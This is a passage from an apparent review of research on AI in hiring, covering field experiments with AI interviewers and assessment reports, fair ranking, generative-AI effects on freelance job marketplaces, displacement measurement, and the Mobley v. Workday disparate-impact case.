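In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) compared traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers while the company was switching to the algorithmic method. The company had hoped to increase diversity, but algorithmic recruitment reduced it. The researchers attribute this mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted, not to bias in the algorithm itself. The company didn't assign the two methods at random, so other changes during the transition could have contributed.

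The order of a list can influence reviewers even without explicit recommendations. Designers of fair rankings often try to give each group equally visible places on the list, known as equal exposure, assuming that equal selection will follow. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 142 online participants in Europe, who shortlisted one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. Half of the candidates had European names, and half had names from countries such as Nigeria or Pakistan. Each list had three versions. One ranked candidates by rated suitability, one usually placed European candidates first, and one usually placed non-European candidates first.

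The researchers reported the relative gap in shortlisting rates. Subtracting it from 1 gives the approximate impact ratio for non-European candidates.

| Order of the list | All tasks | Tasks in which participants relied heavily on the order |
|---|---|---|
| By suitability | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| European candidates favoured | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Non-European candidates favoured | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When the list ranked candidates by suitability, Europeans and non-Europeans had almost equal exposure, but participants still shortlisted Europeans more often. When the ranking favoured non-Europeans, they got much more exposure but were shortlisted only as often as Europeans. An audit of the ranking alone would have missed the difference in shortlisting.

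Participants shortlisted 18% of non-Europeans who had studied and worked in Europe, about the same as Europeans (17%), but only 12% of recent migrants, so names alone don't seem to explain the gap. The migrants' profiles listed foreign employers and universities and used less common terms for the same experience. Raters who couldn't see names or organisations also gave these profiles lower scores, so unfamiliar wording probably accounts for part of the gap. An employer could address that part by training its software and recruiters to recognise equivalent job titles.

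The effect of the order also depended on the task. In jobs where candidates were similar, 31% of those chosen came from the lower half of the list, compared with 18% where candidates varied more. Showing full profiles without an extra click raised that share from 22% to 27%. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference.

People don't always defer to software. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites studies in which people gave too little weight to AI predictions in radiology and judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations. Experiments inside companies give a better idea of how AI changes hiring when someone's job is at stake.

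### AI that conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large US and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The 67,056 eligible applicants were randomly assigned, 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Afterwards, applicants took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

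| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still employed a month after starting. For every 1,000 applicants, that is about ten more offers and eight more people still employed at that point. The company's recruiters had generally expected no improvement, and only 15% of them predicted a higher offer rate.

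The AI may have collected more useful information. Its interviews covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 in the recruiters' interviews, and were less likely to end early because an applicant failed a requirement. However, 7% of AI interviews had a technical failure, and 5% ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI.

But the experiment also changed the recruiters' role. Recruiters in the human group judged people they had interviewed themselves, while those in the AI group reviewed interviews they had taken no part in and knew an AI had conducted. Recruiters in the AI group gave applicants higher interview scores and put more weight on the language test when deciding whom to hire. Some of the effect could therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the applicant, which an employer could also do by having one recruiter interview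 and another decide.

Of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview, 60% were still employed a month after starting, compared with 57% after a human interview. If recruiters had simply become more lenient, the extra hires would probably have left sooner. The retention figures are weaker evidence than the table, because people who accept offers are no longer a random sample of each group. A month is also a short time to judge a worker. A later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that hired workers' productivity did not decline. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes the productivity result as narrower than the others. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the experiment ended.

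Among applicants offered a choice of interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. An employer could treat that choice as information about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. If the firm ignores the choice, it hires more people, including more unsuitable ones. If it uses the choice, strong applicants gain, but weaker ones do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. This holds even when applicants know the firm is watching their choice.

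An experiment like this provides little evidence about automatic rejection. PSG did use an algorithm to reject some online applicants before the interview, based on how much detail they provided, but random assignment began after that step. The result supports using AI to gather information for a person who makes the hiring decision, at least for entry-level jobs of this kind.

### Recruiters with an AI report

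*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; previously *Better Together*) tested what an AI interview adds to a résumé. In the two experiments, an AI interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, rated their skills and wrote a report. Recruiters chose whom to shortlist, and a hiring manager conducted the final interview without knowing which group the candidate came from.

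In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs, and 1,108 completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned these 1,108 to recruiters who saw either the AI report or only the résumé and an automated résumé score. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. At those rates, a manager would need about 22 interviews instead of 34 to find ten people who pass.

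All the candidates in this comparison had completed the AI interview, so differences in who dropped out can't explain the result. The recruiters with the report chose people with weaker résumé scores but better demonstrated skills. But the gap of 17.5 percentage points is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 34 points.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. Some followed the usual process, and others were first invited to an AI interview. About three-quarters of those invited didn't complete it. Finalists from the AI group passed the final interview 20 percentage points more often, but the confidence interval is about −3 to 43 points. The difference also reflects both better information and a change in who remained in the pool. Recruiters with thousands of applicants could also save time by concentrating on people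 above the platform's pass mark. The AI would then work much like a filter, even though a person made the shortlist.

Part of the benefit may come from checking claims on résumés. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether candidates had a skill.

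Older platform records suggest that the report helps most with junior candidates. Given two junior candidates, one who passed the final interview and one who failed, a model using conventional information ranked the successful one higher 62% of the time. Adding the AI report raised this to 79%. For other candidates, it rose from 78% to 86%. Aka and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments may therefore overstate the benefit for more experienced workers.

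Much of the burden falls on applicants. For every 1,000 people invited, about 250 complete the interview, which takes them 125 to 170 hours in total. Two authors work for micro1, the company that runs the platform. The study also measured the manager's decision, not how well people later did the job.

### Recorded interviews and AI scoring

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded audio or video interview, a live online interview or no interview. Roughly 85% continued when there was no interview, 68% when the interview was live and 40% when it was recorded. Recorded interviews therefore cut the share who continued by 53% compared with no interview. In a separate survey experiment, people saw recorded interviews as less fair and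 expected more competition.

Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. But when professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently assessed the same 1,019 interviews, the AI gave women higher scores than the recruiters did. Women's share of the AI's shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher than their share of the recruiters'. The share of applicants from racial groups underrepresented in technology, mainly Black and Hispanic people, was over 7 points higher.

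If equal numbers of men and women applied, and 42% of men but 37% of women completed the interview, women would make up about 47% of those assessed. This drop from 50% is smaller than the difference between the two kinds of shortlist, but the two figures can't be combined to estimate the effect on hiring. To measure that, an employer would need to compare its entire current process with the new one, and count the qualified people who left before the AI could assess them.

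The researchers also checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles 12 months later. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores at predicting whether people had found a job and how senior it was. Avery and colleagues suggest that the recruiters did worse because their scores varied with the time of day, an applicant's first answer influenced how they rated later answers, and they used a narrower range of scores.

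Getting hired depends on what other employers think of an applicant, so it isn't the same as doing the job well. Most Fortune 100 companies were using the same interview platform at the time. If some of the employers who later assessed these applicants used similar software, the platform's scores could predict who would find work partly because similar software influenced the hiring decisions. Job performance ratings would help distinguish scores that predict good work from scores that only match those other employers use.

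### AI that rejects applicants

Earlier trials tested AI that selects or rejects applicants. Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) studied a model that screened résumés. Aka and colleagues report that the model selected better candidates than human reviewers did and led to more interviews for people with non-traditional backgrounds. Jabarian and Henkel add that letting the model override human decisions affected whether candidates accepted offers and how productive they were. Cowgill's study comes closer to testing a hiring filter than the interview experiments do, though it predates today's language models.

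Letting a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee a better choice. Hoffman and colleagues, whom Aka and colleagues also cite, found that managers who overrode job test results hired people who left sooner than those the test would have selected. The value of human review therefore depends on whether the reviewer has information that the software lacks. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants viewed an employer more favorably when a manager reviewed an AI's rejection. Those findings don't show that the reviews changed any decisions, and a reviewer who defers as much as Wilson and colleagues' participants did would change few.

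### Learning about the people a filter rejects

Even a successful trial doesn't solve the selective-labels problem, because the employer never sees how the people it turned down would have performed. Suppose a filter rejects everyone with a career break of more than two years. The employer's next training data will contain no recent hires with such breaks. The next model may then repeat the rule, and the employer will have no job outcomes to check it against.

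Parasurama and Ipeirotis knew managers' decisions only for applicants who had passed the initial screening. To correct for this, they used inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to applicants who passed despite a low chance of doing so. If applicants with a certain kind of résumé had a 10% chance of passing, each one who passed counts as ten. The method works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of passing. It also assumes that those who passed resemble those who didn't in every relevant way that the records leave out.

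Making selection more consistent can make a filter's mistakes harder to discover. A recruiter may reject a résumé on Monday and accept a similar one on Thursday, and if the second applicant is hired, the employer learns how they perform. A filter with a fixed rule treats both résumés the same. If it rejects both, the employer has no performance data from similar applicants to reweight.

Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman proposed a different approach in *Hiring as Exploration*. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted suitability. In simplified form, it ranks people by

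$$\hat q + b\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat q$ is the predicted chance that the applicant is suitable, $\hat\sigma$ measures how uncertain that prediction is, and $b$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose $b = 2$. The employer has seen many applicants of a familiar type and estimates that 40% are suitable, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. It has seen few applicants of another type and estimates that 30% are suitable, with an uncertainty of 15 points. An ordinary filter prefers the familiar type. With the bonus, the familiar type scores $40 + 2 \times 2 = 44$ and the unfamiliar type scores $30 + 2 \times 15 = 60$, so the employer interviews some applicants of the unfamiliar type.

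If the employer interviews 50 of these people and finds only ten suitable, the estimate falls to 20% and the uncertainty to about 6 points. Their score is then about 31, so the employer returns to the familiar type. If 25 are suitable, the estimate rises to 50%, and the employer has found a good group that its old filter would have kept rejecting. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, so it doesn't permanently favour any group.

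Li and colleagues tested the idea on past applications to a large US company. An ordinary predictor selected people more likely to get a job offer than those the company's recruiters had chosen, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The algorithm with the bonus also improved on the recruiters' choices and selected a more diverse group. Because this was a simulation, the researchers had to estimate how applicants the company had never interviewed would have done. Their main measure of success was whether the company would hire someone, which can reproduce its managers' prejudices.

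The bonus directs interviews to the applicants about whom the employer knows least. Letting a random sample past the filter, as Bana recommends, finds good people less efficiently. But it gives a more reliable estimate of how often the filter rejects suitable applicants, because the sample represents everyone the filter rejected. An employer could do both, reserving perhaps a few interviews in every hundred for the random sample. Either way, it has to hire some of these applicants, because an interview alone shows only what the interviewer thinks of them.

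### Where the extra hires come from

None of these trials can show whether a company's extra hires would otherwise have worked for another employer, or whether they took jobs other applicants would have got. Jabarian and Henkel note that qualified applicants in their market often apply to several recruiting firms at once. If PSG had used a human interviewer, some of the eight additional people per 1,000 who were still employed after a month might therefore have joined a competitor.

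PSG could make extra offers because its clients needed a steady supply of staff and its recruiters judged each applicant against a quality standard. If every recruiting firm in the country adopted the same AI interviewer, the number of call-centre jobs would limit how many more people the firms could hire.

Five months after Aka and colleagues' second experiment, 21% of those who had failed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had never completed it. Some applicants rejected by one company therefore found work elsewhere. But their profiles don't show who would have got those jobs if these applicants hadn't applied for them.

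## Evidence from whole job marketplaces

A job marketplace's records can show whether an applicant rejected by one employer found work with another. They can also show whether a tool that helps some employers or applicants increases total hiring or only changes who hires and who gets hired.

The best-documented marketplaces are for freelance work. On Freelancer.com, employers post a task, workers reply with a price and a short proposal, and the site's software ranks the applications. The ranking depends mostly on a worker's reputation on the site and does not use the price or the proposal, so it works as a hiring filter that all employers there share. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used clicks and rankings to estimate how many applications employers consider. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a coding job drew 29 applications on average, and the employer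 considered about 12 of them. Afterwards, the average was 63 applications, and the employer considered about 17.

Freelance markets differ from ordinary employment. The jobs often take only hours or days, workers compete on price, and employers can see ratings from earlier clients, which ordinary employers usually don't have. A freelancer can also take several jobs in a month, so one employer's hire doesn't necessarily deprive another of that worker, whereas someone hired for an ordinary job leaves the market.

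### Recommending workers to employers

Marketplaces can use software to find more candidates as well as to rank them. In John Horton's *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations* (2017), an algorithm recommended suitable workers to randomly chosen employers on an online labour market. Among employers with technical vacancies, those who got recommendations had a 20% higher fill rate than those who didn't (for example, 60% rather than 50%). The recommendations helped most with openings that were likely to attract few applicants.

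The extra hires could have displaced people whom the algorithm didn't recommend. Horton checked for this and found no evidence that employers hired fewer of them. However, the check covers only candidates for the same openings, so it would miss the loss to a second employer if a recommended worker turned down that employer's job to take the first. That is a bigger concern in ordinary employment.

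### More job posts, the same number of hires

A tool that made it easier to post jobs had a less favourable result. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) studied 181,962 new employers on an online labour market who had started to write their first job post. About half, chosen at random, could ask a language model for a first draft, and about 75% of the posts from this group began that way. Applicants got no such help. A match meant the employer hired someone within 14 days.

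The table converts the results to figures per 1,000 employers who started a post.

| | No AI draft offered | AI draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| Job posts published | 248 | 304 |
| Applications received | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Employers who hired | 48 | 48 |

Each hire took about 109 applications instead of 84. A later version of the study, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), gives slightly different estimates. Employers with access to the tool were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but did not make more matches.

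Wiles and Horton give two reasons. Many of the additional posts came from employers who weren't serious about hiring, and the AI made posts more generic, which gave applicants less information. The hiring figures don't show how much each reason mattered. If none of the 56 additional posts had led to a hire and the AI had changed nothing else, the number of hires would still have been 48. There is separate evidence that the posts became more alike, but it is less clear how many hires were lost as a result.

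The tool also removed a clue that applicants had relied on. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* explains that a long, detailed post used to indicate that an employer was serious, because it took time to write. With AI, even employers who spent very little time on their posts produced ones of normal length.

Each employer saved a few minutes, and those from outside the main English-speaking countries also attracted more applicants. Jobseekers lost time on applications that were less likely to succeed. Wiles and Horton estimate that the overall loss per post was six times the value of the time employers saved. Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, to use the tool. That might deter people who only want to see who is available, though the experiment didn't test it.

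### What a tailored proposal used to reveal

Applicants' writing also used to be informative because it took effort. Galdin and Silbert measured this using data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the task. The total ranged from 0 to 18, with extra weight on how closely the proposal fitted the job. In a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

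Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. By spring 2024, it helped only as much as asking for $15 less.

The scores had also stopped predicting good work. Before ChatGPT, each additional point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the hired worker would complete the job with a five-star rating. The 2024 data showed no detectable link. They covered only 1,659 hires, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

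Data on how long workers spent on each application suggest why. Before ChatGPT, a worker's proposals tended to be better tailored when that worker spent longer on them. Proposals from the platform's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among these AI proposals, the ones workers spent longer on tended to score lower. Time spent on the application still predicted whether the worker would do the job well, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the text.

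These measurements don't isolate the effect of AI writing. Language models can also write code, so the tasks employers outsource and the workers who can complete them may have changed over the same period.

### A simulation without written proposals

Galdin and Silbert's best-known result, that able workers are hired 19% less often, comes from a simulation. They built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers and employers make decisions, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. In the model, workers differ in ability and in cost, the least they would accept for doing the job. As in Spence's theory, able workers find a good proposal easier to write, so they put more effort into it. The researchers did not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from each worker's price and time spent, by working out which ability and cost would make those choices sensible.

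They then removed proposals from the model and recalculated everyone's decisions. Employers could now see only prices and a few traits, such as reputation and country, which explained about 3% of the variation in ability. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The changes also depended on workers' costs.

| Change in chance of being hired | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
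|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by ability | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Bottom fifth by ability | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly once employers chose mainly on price. The share of jobs filled fell only slightly, from 40.9% to 40.2%. Workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market, while employers gained slightly because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires. An employer looking at its own results might therefore see little reason to fix the problem.

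The simulation is more extreme than what happened on the site. It gives proposals no value, whereas employers in 2024 still treated a better-tailored one as worth $15. It also keeps everything else as it was before ChatGPT. Actual winning prices fell by about 5%, as in the simulation, but the average price all applicants asked fell by almost as much. So the 19% is best read as an estimate of what would happen if written proposals became useless, not as a count of able workers who lost jobs to AI.

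### What employers did when the tool arrived

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the months around the launch of the same writing tool, using data on 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. It measures tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post. Workers used the tool for 16.8% of applications after the launch.

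The link between tailoring and getting a callback (a message from the employer) weakened by 52%. It began weakening in the first month, and the drop was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site (51%) than among those who hadn't (28.5%).

The decline also hurt people who still spent time tailoring proposals without the tool. The link weakened by 70% for proposals written with it and by 36% for the rest. Employers couldn't see who had used AI, so they seem to have given less weight to good writing in general.

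Employers instead gave more weight to reputation, and its link with callbacks grew by 22%. This moved hiring closer to Qian and Yu's screening rule, which relies on past records. Giving reputation more weight favours established workers over newcomers, who have no ratings.

Cui and colleagues found no change in pay or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed task. The hiring result is consistent with the simulation, which predicts almost no change in the number of hires. The simulation's main prediction is about which workers get hired, and Cui and colleagues could not test it directly because they had no measure of ability. The steady completion rate is some reassurance that the workers hired were not less able, although AI may also have helped weaker workers finish their tasks.

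Workers who gained access to the tool received about 5% more callbacks than the comparison group, but Cui and colleagues don't consider this result robust. It depends on the two groups otherwise following the same trend, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the tool's launch. The study also covers only the first five months, when workers still wrote many proposals without AI.

### When writing help adds information

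AI help doesn't always make applications less informative, but it can. Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT, and evaluators judged their expertise. The researchers knew each person's background, so they could count the evaluators' errors. Access to ChatGPT increased these errors by 4% to 9% on average and made evaluators 6% to 9% more willing to seek costlier evidence, such as background checks.

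However, evaluators judged people from countries where English isn't the main language more accurately when those people had access to ChatGPT. In this group, it improved experts' pitches much more than non-experts', plausibly because poor English had hidden what the experts knew, while the non-experts had less to express. An employer that penalises all AI-assisted writing could therefore lose good candidates.

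Simpler writing help had a clearer benefit. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which an online labour market randomly offered new jobseekers software that improved their résumés. Nearly half a million people took part, and those offered it were 8% more likely to get hired. An earlier version with the same title (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports that the résumés had fewer spelling and grammar errors, and that the weakest writers improved most. According to Cui and colleagues, employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired.

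Correcting a spelling mistake makes a worker's real experience easier to read, but a generated proposal can also make a worker seem to understand the job when they don't. The résumé experiment tested only the first kind of help, so it doesn't show that employers would be equally satisfied after hiring from generated proposals.

### Limiting applications

If applying takes almost no effort, a marketplace can limit the number of applications. Baek and colleagues cite a field experiment by Horton and co-authors (2024) in which a cap on applications per opening improved efficiency. A cap helps most when employers ignore many of the applications they receive. If an employer considers only 17 of 63 applications, the other 46 applicants have wasted their time.

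A cap on applications helps people who apply before it is reached, because they face fewer rivals. It also helps employers, who have fewer applications to review. Later applicants save the effort of applying but lose any chance of the job, and the employer loses too if one of them would have been the best choice.

Speed could then matter more than suitability. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, half of the applications arrived within nine minutes of the job post. If a marketplace accepted only the first 20 applications, a popular job could close within minutes, which would favor people who use automatic alerts or software that applies for them. A marketplace could avoid this by collecting applications for a day and drawing 20 at random, but the draw could exclude the best applicant.

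Freelancer.com limits each worker's applications instead. In 2023, free members could send six a month, while the $8.95 plan allowed 100. The AI tool came with plans starting at that price, and workers on those plans sent about 85% of all applications in Cui and colleagues' data. This kind of limit makes people choose more carefully, but those who can't or won't pay can apply for fewer jobs.

### Showing how much competition there is

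A marketplace can also tell job seekers how much competition there is for an opening and let them decide whether to apply. Baek and colleagues cite several studies in which information about competition improved efficiency, and they use their own model of congestion to explain why employers could use such information too.

Seeing how many others are applying can encourage jobseekers rather than deter them. In Laura Gee's *The More You Know* (2019), LinkedIn showed some of 2.3 million jobseekers how many people had started an application for a job. Those who saw the number were 3.5% more likely to finish their own application, and the increase was larger for women. Employers gained a larger applicant pool with more women in it, but those already applying faced slightly more competition. Jobseekers may take a high number as evidence that a job is good, or may prefer knowing the number to not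 knowing it.

Telling jobseekers that AI will do the matching can discourage them from taking part. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports that in a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower among those told this than among those told that people would do the matching or told nothing about it. The notices that New York requires might have a similar effect.

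### Limited signals of interest

Employers could once tell from a tailored proposal that a worker cared about that particular job, but AI can now write a hundred enthusiastic letters. A marketplace can restore some of that information by giving each worker a small number of signals of interest to send, because AI can't increase that number.

Suppose two employers can each interview one of two equally good applicants, and anyone they interview will pass and accept an offer. If the employers choose at random, half the time they pick the same person and fill only one job, so they average 1.5 hires. If each applicant signals interest to a different employer, and each employer interviews the applicant who signaled to it, both jobs get filled.

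Coles, Kushnir and Niederle (2013) analyse this idea in *Preference Signaling in Matching Markets*. In their model, letting each worker send one signal increases the number of matches and makes workers better off on average. The effect on employers is ambiguous, because a worker is more likely to accept an offer from the employer they signalled to and more likely to reject an offer from a rival. Signals help most when the numbers of workers and jobs are similar.

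The American Economic Association runs such a scheme, which lets each new economist send two signals. It suits a profession whose applicants know the employers well. But someone applying for entry-level work at 30 companies may not know where a signal would help most, and could waste it on an employer whose filter will reject them anyway.

### Measuring displacement

Even a large randomised trial can make a transfer of jobs look like an increase. In the trial of résumé help, which found an 8% result, if each group would otherwise have got 100 jobs and the help moved four from the group without it to the group with it, the totals would be 96 and 104. That is a gap of about 8%, with no new jobs created. In reality both groups also competed with established workers, so any losses would have been spread more widely and been harder to see. Trials of AI interviews inside single firms have the same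 problem.

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used an experiment to look for such losses from a programme that helped young, educated jobseekers in France find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible jobseekers to help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose who would get the help within each market.

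The first step lets researchers detect displacement. If the programme takes jobs from people outside it, those people will do worse in places where many of their competitors get help than in places where none do. Researchers can't make that comparison in an ordinary trial, because all the untreated participants face the same competition.

After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those outside it. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly from taking jobs that would otherwise have gone to eligible jobseekers who hadn't received help. This displacement was greatest in weak labour markets and where jobseekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

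Researchers could test a hiring filter in the same way by varying the share of employers that use it. Suppose 60% of new hires stay for a year in markets where no employer has the filter. In other markets, a random half of employers adopt it, and the two groups make equal numbers of hires. The table shows two possible results.

| | Hires who stay, employers with the filter | Hires who stay, employers without it | Whole market |
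|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only redirects good workers | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Filter improves matches | 70% | 60% | 65% |

Within these markets, the filter appears to add ten percentage points in either case. Only the comparison with markets that have no filter can show whether employers using the filter gained workers that employers without it lost.

The same trial could follow jobseekers and record who ends up with no job, by race, sex and age. It could also test monoculture directly. In some markets, every participating employer would use one vendor's model, and in others each would use a different vendor's. If more people in the single-vendor markets were rejected by every participating employer they applied to, researchers could check whether those people stayed out of work or found jobs with employers outside the trial, which they couldn't determine from the pymetrics records.

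Such a trial would need many separate markets, since 50 towns provide only 50 independent observations of how a market responds, however many people apply. Commuting and remote work would make the towns less separate. A freelance platform could use job categories as markets and would already have the records, but its workers have ratings and can take several jobs at once, so the results would be a poor guide to ordinary employment. For warehouse or office jobs, researchers would have to link employers' application records to payroll or tax data, and persuade competing companies to use randomly assigned filters.

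## Court cases and complaints over hiring filters

A court can order a company to hand over records about its filter, while researchers need the company's consent to study it. The largest case so far, *Mobley v. Workday*, involves more than 15,000 people. Judges have ruled on which claims may go ahead, but none of the cases described here has led to a trial finding that a filter discriminated.

### How a disparate-impact claim proceeds

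Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Someone who sues over a neutral rule with an unequal effect has to identify a specific practice, show a significant disparity between groups, and show that the practice caused it. Suppose a warehouse's filter advances 60% of men and 45% of women. A woman it rejected would have to show that the filter caused the gap, and not, for example, an earlier question about forklift licences.

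If she succeeds, the employer has to show that the filter is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might do this by showing that people with higher scores stay longer or get better ratings once hired.

Even then, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative must serve the employer's purpose with a smaller gap between groups. If the filter uses a learned predictor, an expert can look for an alternative by retraining the model with different inputs and comparing the versions. In this invented example, equal numbers of men and women apply, and every version advances the same total number of applicants.

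| Version of the model | Expected share of hires who stay a year | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 70% | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Ignores career breaks | 70% | 56% | 49% | 0.88 |
| Ignores career breaks and past shift patterns | 66% | 53% | 52% | 0.98 |

The middle version is a strong alternative because the employer loses nothing by using it. The last version would lead to an argument about how much accuracy an employer must give up. The selective-labels problem makes the retention figures uncertain. The applicant can't run this search without the model and its data, which usually belong to the vendor.

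An employer can't defend a filter just by pointing to equal hiring rates at the end of the process. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a case about a written promotion test. The agencies' "bottom line" approach therefore doesn't stop a rejected applicant from suing over one stage of the process.

Age claims fall under a different law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. An employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it can win even if a less discriminatory alternative exists. People must opt in to a group lawsuit under this law, unlike a typical class action, which includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out. Federal courts disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age.

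### Whether a vendor can be liable

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting platform and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent*.

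Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its customers keep "full control and human oversight of their hiring process", and that its tools only compare an applicant's listed qualifications with those the employer wants.

Workday argued in court that the discrimination laws don't cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal laws on race, age and disability all define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Mobley had alleged that employers let Workday's software decide which applicants to reject or advance, which is a traditional part of an employer's job. If they did, Workday can be liable as their agent.

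Judge Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate and drops everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know, so it couldn't have intended to discriminate, and if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

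At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Workday's software did. Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about an unequal effect isn't the same as intending it.

She did treat Mobley's run of rejections as support for his disparate-impact claim. She considered it similar to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants with his traits, and even more compelling because the employers came from many industries. That was enough to let the claim proceed, but it is weak statistical evidence. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, by the plaintiffs' figures from a Workday witness, employers across the platform received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million offers in 2024,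 or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If Mobley had a 7.6% chance at each job, independent of the others, 100 straight rejections would happen about once in 2,700 times. If his chance was 2%, they would happen 13% of the time. One person's record also can't separate the effect of race or age from that of anything else employers disliked on the résumé.

An appeals court could still overturn the agency ruling. A vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor, because in common law an agent acts under someone else's control, and employers can't see or direct how Workday's models reach a score. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it, and that employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule them or cancel the contract.

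The plaintiffs need employers to have enough control over Workday to make it their agent, but not so much that suing Workday becomes redundant. An earlier appeals decision, *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, protects individual supervisors from liability, partly because employers already control them closely. Judge Lin found that this reasoning didn't apply to Workday, because nobody had alleged that its customers controlled it that closely.

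### One policy or hundreds of separate ones

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California made the age claim a group case in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). People aged 40 or over can join if they have applied through Workday since September 2020 and Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. In addition, either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the application automatically.

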